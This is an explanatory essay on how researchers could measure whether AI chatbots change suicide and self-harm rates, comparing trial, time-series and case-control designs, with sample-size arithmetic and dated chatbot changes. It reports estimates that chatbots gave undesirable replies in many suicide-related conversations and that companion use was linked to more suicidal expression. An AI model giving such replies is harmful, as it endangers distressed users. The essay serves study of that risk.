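Recommendation feeds on social media are a partial precedent for chatbots. Like a chatbot, a feed shows each person different material and responds to what they do, and the company can change how it works at any time. The inquest into Molly Russell's death examined this kind of exposure. But a feed mostly selects from posts that other people have written, so researchers can compare people who saw the same post. They can rarely do this with a chatbot reply, because few people other than the user will ever see it.

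Search engines also give different answers to different people, but they can show everyone who searches about suicide the same crisis line number. Researchers can study that number as a single exposure. According to research that Nepal and colleagues cite, only a minority of people who see the number call it.

Crisis lines are the closest precedent because every call is different. Two teams evaluated 988 without knowing what counsellors had said to callers. They asked whether the service, or extra capacity to answer calls, had changed the number of deaths. Researchers could study access to one version of a chatbot in the same way, and the average effect would be meaningful even though every user had a different conversation. But the estimate would apply only to that version, which the company might replace before the study ended.

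## Designs that could measure a chatbot's effect on self-harm

To avoid confounding by indication, researchers need exposure to chatbots to vary for some reason other than people's distress. The table lists five possible designs, from most to least convincing.

| Design | Exposure | Outcome | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | A version or safety feature that the company assigns by chance | Deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, from linked records | Users assigned the other version | Too few deaths, or records that nobody can link |
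| Staggered rollout | A feature or law that reaches places at different times | Emergency visits | Places still waiting | The early places may already have been on a different course |
| Time series around a dated change | An outage, ban, age limit or model withdrawal | Daily or weekly emergency visits | A forecast from earlier data | The effect is too small, or something else happened at the same time |
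| Case-control study | Use of a chatbot, or a particular kind of reply | Deaths or hospital-treated self-harm | Similar people who did not harm themselves | Unmeasured distress and deleted chats |
| Case-crossover study | Use in the hours or days before self-harm | Hospital-treated self-harm | The same person at an earlier time | A crisis that was already getting worse |

In the first three designs, a company, a government or a technical fault largely determines who is exposed. In the last two, users decide for themselves, so researchers have to adjust for the reasons for their choices.

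The designs would rank differently if the question were whether chatbots in general do more harm than good. A company's trial compares two versions of its chatbot, and the safer one could still be worse than no chatbot. An outage or a ban removes the chatbot, so a time series can address that question more directly, if it can detect an effect.

### What monthly counts can reveal

The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, or about 4,070 a month. A count of independent events typically varies by about its square root, which here is 64. In 19 months out of 20, chance alone moves the monthly total by no more than about twice that, or roughly 125 deaths (3%), in either direction.

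Suppose that 5% of these deaths would occur anyway among people who confide in a chatbot, and that confiding raises their risk by 20%. The total then rises by

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

A 1% rise would be about 41 deaths a month, a third of the chance variation. Collecting more months of data improves detection only slowly. Even with a perfect forecast, researchers would need about 19 months of data for the usual 80% chance of detecting the rise. No forecast is that good, because suicide trends can shift by more than 1% in a year for other reasons, as the dispute over 988 showed.

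Emergency visits are more common than deaths. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* reports an average of 13,889 such visits a month in 2025 at the American hospitals with consistent records.

| Monthly count, United States | Average | Chance variation (95%) | Assumed share of cases among exposed users | Extra cases if their risk rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides, all ages | 4,070 | ±125 (3.1%) | 5% | 41 (1%) |
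| Emergency visits, all ages | 13,889 | ±231 (1.7%) | 5% | 139 (1%) |
| Emergency visits, ages 12–17 | 3,295 | ±113 (3.4%) | 30% | 198 (6%) |

Counting visits instead of deaths reduces the chance variation, but not by enough to reveal the effect. Looking only at teenagers increases the variation again, but the effect becomes visible because exposed users account for a much bigger share of the cases. The 30% is an illustration, but it is plausible because about a fifth of young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and those in distress are probably over-represented among them.

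Real counts also vary by more than chance, with school terms, epidemics and changes in how hospitals record injuries. Felton's forecast of girls' self-harm visits had a margin of about 7% either way, too wide to detect a 6% rise. But Felton used a survey of a sample of hospitals, and forecasts from the newer system may be more precise because it takes records directly from thousands of hospitals.

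The number of hospital visits also depends on how many people seek help after harming themselves. In a 2023 survey, 9% of American high school students reported a suicide attempt in the past year, but only 2% reported one that needed treatment from a doctor or nurse. If a chatbot persuaded more of the other students who had attempted suicide to go to hospital, visits would rise while the users became safer. Researchers would need to check whether the extra patients had more serious injuries or had sought help sooner.

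Daily data let researchers see whether a rise began before or after a change to a chatbot. Researchers can also combine data from many short events, which monthly totals would blur. Hospitals usually send their data within 24 hours. But daily data don't remove any of the chance variation. Teenagers make about 108 hospital visits a day, and chance moves that number by about 19% either way.

### Outages, bans and withdrawn models

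Several changes to chatbots have dates that researchers could use.

| Date | Change | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play | Few users compared with today's chatbots |
| April 2023 | ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | Few people relied on it yet, and some got round the block |
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT partly failed for several hours | Most requests still worked |
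| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT gained parental controls | Families choose whether to use them |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | Time limits came first |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again | Very few people still chose it |

Outages are the cleanest of these events because they have nothing to do with users' distress, but they are short and often partial. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35% in June 2025 and that the worst period lasted six hours. American hospitals in the surveillance data would normally see about 114 visits for suspected attempts in six hours. If one in ten of those patients would have been using ChatGPT, and 35% of that group couldn't, the outage would have affected about four people. Even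 if losing access doubled their risk, there would be only four extra visits, and the total varies by chance by about 21 in either direction. Researchers would have to combine about 56 such outages to detect a doubling of risk among the people affected.

A complete outage would give a stronger test. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) records one in July 2026 that left users in many countries unable to use ChatGPT. But an outage can show only what happens when people lose a chatbot for a few hours, and many of them will try another one in that time. It would be little help in measuring the effect of having confided in a chatbot for months.

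Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which came after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal information, lasted longer. But Italy has only a little over 300 suicides a month, and that number varies by about 11% either way by chance. ChatGPT was also only a few months old at the time.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 probably changed more conversations about suicide than any other event in the table. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published test results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable replies in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so replies in ordinary ones were probably better throughout. Still, if poor replies cause much self-harm, an improvement this large should have reduced it.

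The same release also removed a model that some users thought of as a companion. Better replies and the loss of a companion could have changed self-harm in opposite directions in the same week, and a time series would show only their combined effect.

When OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, the exposure was simpler, but it affected far too few people for a study to detect a change in suicides. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With 900 million weekly users, that is at most 900,000 people. At the world's average suicide rate, about seven of them would die by suicide each month. If losing GPT-4o doubled their risk, there would be about seven more deaths a month worldwide.

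A model's launch can be harder to study than its withdrawal, because the change that follows may be gradual. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Reddit posts about emotional uses of ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out. That rise was gradual.

Character.AI's age limit is a better candidate because it created a comparison group. The company announced the limit on 29 October (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), and open-ended chats ended for users under 18 on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Researchers could compare emergency visits by 16- and 17-year-olds with visits by people aged 18 and 19, who kept their access.

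However, the drop in teenagers' use may not have a clear start date. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) says the company planned to limit teenagers' chat time until the ban took effect. Girls' self-harm visits also change sharply around the new year, so the comparison would need data from several earlier winters. And if Character.AI's users accounted for 5% of teenage visits, their risk would have to change by about two-thirds before the effect on one month's total could be distinguished from chance.

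### The nearest existing study

Nobody seems to have published a study of recorded self-harm before and after a change to a chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using Reddit posts instead of medical records. It listed 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026, and analysed the 19 that had a clear date and enough posts.

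The team collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected chatbots, starting 90 days before each change and ending 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers then fitted an interrupted time series to all 19 events together, so that each estimate also drew on data from the other events. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for wider changes in what people were posting.

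After an average disruption, the odds that a post contained suicidal expression rose by 11.5% (95% interval: a 1% fall to a 25% rise). The rise was larger when the disruption removed something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, with the change in the odds 46% greater than for milder disruptions (10% to 91%).

The average is hard to trust because the team included a change only if it cut off access completely or users had visibly reacted badly to it. Some studies of celebrity suicides had the same problem. The comparison between severe and mild changes is more reliable, because the milder changes were chosen for having upset people.

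Posts are also a poor measure of self-harm. Upset users may post more while contented ones stay quiet, which would raise the share of suicidal posts even if nobody's risk had changed. The software was trained on a forum for suicidal people, so it might mislabel a user who wrote that a companion had "died". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a Harvard Business School paper in which the share of posts about mental health on Replika's forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the 2023 change, a fivefold increase but only about one extra post in 190.

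Distress after losing a chatbot does not show that using it was good for people, because someone who gives up an addictive drug can also feel worse at first. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit posts by users of AI companions with posts by three matched groups, and estimated that companion use increased suicidal expression by 28% to 52%, depending on the group. Gaining and losing a companion might both do harm. People might also already be struggling when they take up companions or write about losing them.

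### Rollouts that reach some people first

When a feature or a law is introduced in different places at different times, researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare changes in places that have it with changes in places that don't have it yet. Hansen and colleagues' study of the 988 crisis line suggests that comparing states can rule out even modest changes in deaths, if exposure actually differs between them.

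State laws on chatbots offer one such opportunity. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's at the start of 2026, and that Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws. California requires chatbots to remind young users every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. But a company may find it simpler to give every American the same reminders, which would leave no difference between states to compare. The reminders may also have too small an effect to detect in data on emergency visits.

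Companies often release features gradually. By January 2026, OpenAI was using software in most of its markets to estimate whether users were under 18, so it could have compared those markets with the rest. Comparing countries could mislead, however, if the company starts where regulators are strictest or where problems are worst. If it chose the order at random, the early and late groups would be similar on average, and researchers wouldn't have to assume that their trends would have matched without the feature.

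An optional feature is harder to evaluate because users choose whether to turn it on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, released from 7 May 2026, that lets adults name someone OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. The contact must accept within a week, and trained staff review each case before sending an alert. People who have someone to name, and choose to name them, probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would make the feature look protective even if the alerts did nothing.

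OpenAI could avoid this by inviting randomly chosen users to set up the feature. Researchers would compare everyone who was invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone who wasn't. But if invitations raised enrolment from 2% to 12%, only a tenth of the invited group would be using the feature because of the invitation, so the difference between the groups would be about a tenth of the feature's effect on those people.

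### How large a trial would have to be

For a trial with two equal groups and deaths as its outcome, the number of deaths needed is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln RR)²,

where RR is the rate ratio the trial should be able to detect and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect. To detect a 10% fall in deaths, where RR is 0.9, the trial needs about 2,800 deaths across both groups. At the American rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, that takes 20 million person-years, such as 10 million users in each group for a year.

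Only the largest platforms have enough users to supply this. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, which would be more than 200 million people a week at its current size. A companion app with 2 million American users would need ten years to supply the same amount.

Even 20 million person-years would be too few if most users never saw the feature under test. If only a tenth of deaths occur among users who would ever see it, a 10% fall in deaths among those users is a 1% fall overall. Detecting an effect a tenth the size would take about a hundred times as many deaths, roughly 310,000, and therefore 2.2 billion person-years, which is more than the number of people who use ChatGPT.

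A trial should therefore start following people when they would first see the feature, for example when they first mention suicidal thoughts. If one in 370 people with such thoughts dies each year, the rate used earlier, the trial would need about a million person-years to record 2,800 deaths. That is feasible for ChatGPT, which may have 1.8 million users a week who show signs of planning or intending suicide. Counting hospital visits as well as deaths would reduce the trial's size further, because the surveillance system records more than three visits for suspected attempts for every death.

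Researchers would also have to test something that stays in use for the whole trial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as withdrawn in March 2026, about four months after its release. At that pace, a year-long trial comparing two models is hardly practical. A company could instead randomize a rule that carries over from one model to the next, such as how often a chatbot repeats its advice to seek help after the user has refused.

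### Case-control studies with transcripts

A case-control study starts with people who have harmed themselves and looks back at what they were exposed to, so it needs far fewer people. Suppose 20% of comparable users received a certain kind of reply, and it raises the odds of self-harm by half. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase with about 530 cases and 530 controls.

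The cases should be everyone in a given place and period who died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. The 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found in news reports would be unsuitable. Reporters covered them because a chatbot was involved, so all 36 people had necessarily been exposed to one.

Controls should come from the same population as the cases. To test whether using a chatbot affects risk, researchers would choose people of the same age and sex from the same area who were alive on the day the case died, whether or not they used one. To test the effect of certain replies, they would choose other users of the same chatbot who had mentioned suicidal thoughts in the same week. Cases and controls should have been equally distressed before the replies in question, and whoever classifies the replies shouldn't know which users later harmed themselves.

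Volunteers would make poor controls because people have little reason to donate a conversation that went well. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, has gathered almost 450 accounts of people who became delusional while using chatbots, many with chat logs. Mills Rodrigo notes that the collection has selection bias because people choose whether to submit to it. The logs are still useful for studying how such conversations develop.

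Deleted chats can reverse the result. In a hypothetical study of 200 cases and 200 controls, 80 people in each group received a reply that looked harmful but had no effect. The researchers count anyone whose chats are missing as unexposed.

| Who deleted the chats | Cases with the reply on record | Controls with the reply on record | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |
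| Half of the exposed cases and a tenth of the exposed controls | 40 of 200 | 72 of 200 | 0.44 |
| Half of the exposed controls and none of the exposed cases | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 2.7 |

People who plan to end their lives may erase their chats first, which would make the reply look protective. But a family or a court may preserve a dead user's chats while survivors delete conversations that embarrass them, which would make the same reply look dangerous. Leaving out everyone with deleted chats would not solve the problem, since in the second row of the table it would only move the odds ratio from 0.44 to 0.56.

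A company could reduce this bias by recording the date and type of each chatbot reply before a user deletes the text. But someone who deletes a conversation about suicide probably expects no trace of it to remain. Without such a record, researchers should at least report how the result would change if all the missing chats had been harmful and if none had.

### Each person as their own control

A case-crossover study compares the same people at different times. In a hypothetical study of 300 people who needed treatment for self-harm, researchers compare the day before the self-harm with the same weekday four weeks earlier. Sixty people had a long conversation with a chatbot only on the day before, 20 had one only on the earlier day, and the other 220 had one on both days or on neither. The odds ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3.

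Childhood trauma or a long-standing illness cannot explain this result, because each person had the same history on both days. But a recent crisis can, because someone whose relationship has just ended may talk to a chatbot all evening and also be in more danger that night. Researchers could check this by making the same comparison for phone calls or messages to friends. If those had also tripled, long conversations with the chatbot would look more like a sign of the crisis than a cause of it.

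The method works best for triggers that act quickly and then wear off. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of chatbot users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If harm builds up that slowly, the earlier day may already fall within the harmful period, and comparing the two days would underestimate the effect. A comparison day several months earlier would avoid this, but much else in the person's life would have been different then.

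### Withholding a safeguard

In a trial of a safety feature, some people in danger use a chatbot that lacks the feature. If the feature cut deaths by 10%, a trial with 2,800 deaths would have about 150 more in the comparison group than in the group with the feature. An independent committee could stop the trial early if the benefit became clear, but only after many deaths had occurred.

That is a strong objection to withholding something that experts have good reason to think works, or that burdens users very little, such as a crisis line number. It is much weaker when nobody knows which option is safer. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots already differ in whether they keep recommending outside help after a user refuses it, and one of these two approaches may be leading to more deaths than the other. Companies could find out by randomly assigning users to one or the other, which would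 add no known risk.

Delaying a feature is also easier to defend than removing one, especially if the company could not have given it to everyone at once. Releasing an untested feature to all users is no safer for them than a trial. If the feature raised deaths by 10%, a full release would expose twice as many people as a trial that gave it to half of users, and the company would probably never know about the increase.

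### Consent and privacy

Companies routinely test changes on their users, usually with no more consent than the terms of service. In 2014 Facebook faced public anger after researchers revealed that they had altered the emotional content of almost 700,000 people's feeds without asking. An experiment on suicidal users would deserve closer scrutiny than that one received.

Asking for consent in the middle of a crisis would be intrusive, and the people who agreed would not be typical. Companies could instead ask when someone opens an account, and let them withdraw later. Minors are harder to include. Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody, so asking a parent for permission could reveal what they wanted to keep private. Ethics committees can waive consent for studies that use only existing records, but many users would still object to a stranger reading what they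 wrote during a crisis. Some might stop confiding in the chatbot if they heard about such a study, which would change the behaviour under study.

Do and colleagues did not need formal ethical approval because they used public posts. But they acknowledged that people writing about grief or a crisis may not have expected researchers to collect their words, and they reported results only for whole forums. Private chatbot conversations need stronger protection. Software inside the company could do much of the work and give researchers only labels such as "mentioned suicidal thoughts" or "received a crisis number".

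### Who holds the data

Chatbot companies have the conversations and health agencies have the records of deaths and hospital visits, so neither can measure the effect alone. A trusted third party could link their data. The company would send it users' identifying details and which trial group each user was in, but no chats. A registry would mark who had died, and researchers would receive only the totals for each group. In the United States, the National Death Index already matches names and birth dates to death certificates for approved health research. The main weakness is that many people use chatbots under a nickname or without an account, which makes them hard to match. Countries where everyone has a national identity number, such as Denmark, could link records more reliably if users agreed to supply theirs.

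Outsiders can't currently count the relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues found no complete public source, so they combined OpenAI's 0.15% figure with estimates of web traffic and user numbers. This gave about 4 million American conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require anyone to combine or publish those reports. California's law on companion chatbots calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Such reports could show what chatbots did, but not what happened to the users.

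Proposals for better access are still general. In October 2026, researchers from dozens of universities met in North Carolina for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that they agreed to build shared research infrastructure and coordinate with industry, and that their seven priorities include crises and deaths. A World Health Organization workshop in January had recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Neither group can force companies to take part. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified in favour of Washington's law, told Mills Rodrigo that he would like "more data transparency from the big model companies".

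A company could divide the United States into regions, randomly choose which half gets a new safety feature first, and publish the list. Researchers could then compare emergency visits in the two halves using records that hospitals already send. For teenagers, chance alone would produce a difference of no more than about 3% over six months in 19 trials out of 20, although differences between regions would add to that. The trial would miss a smaller effect, but it would cost very little and need no personal data, so no chats or names would leave the company.
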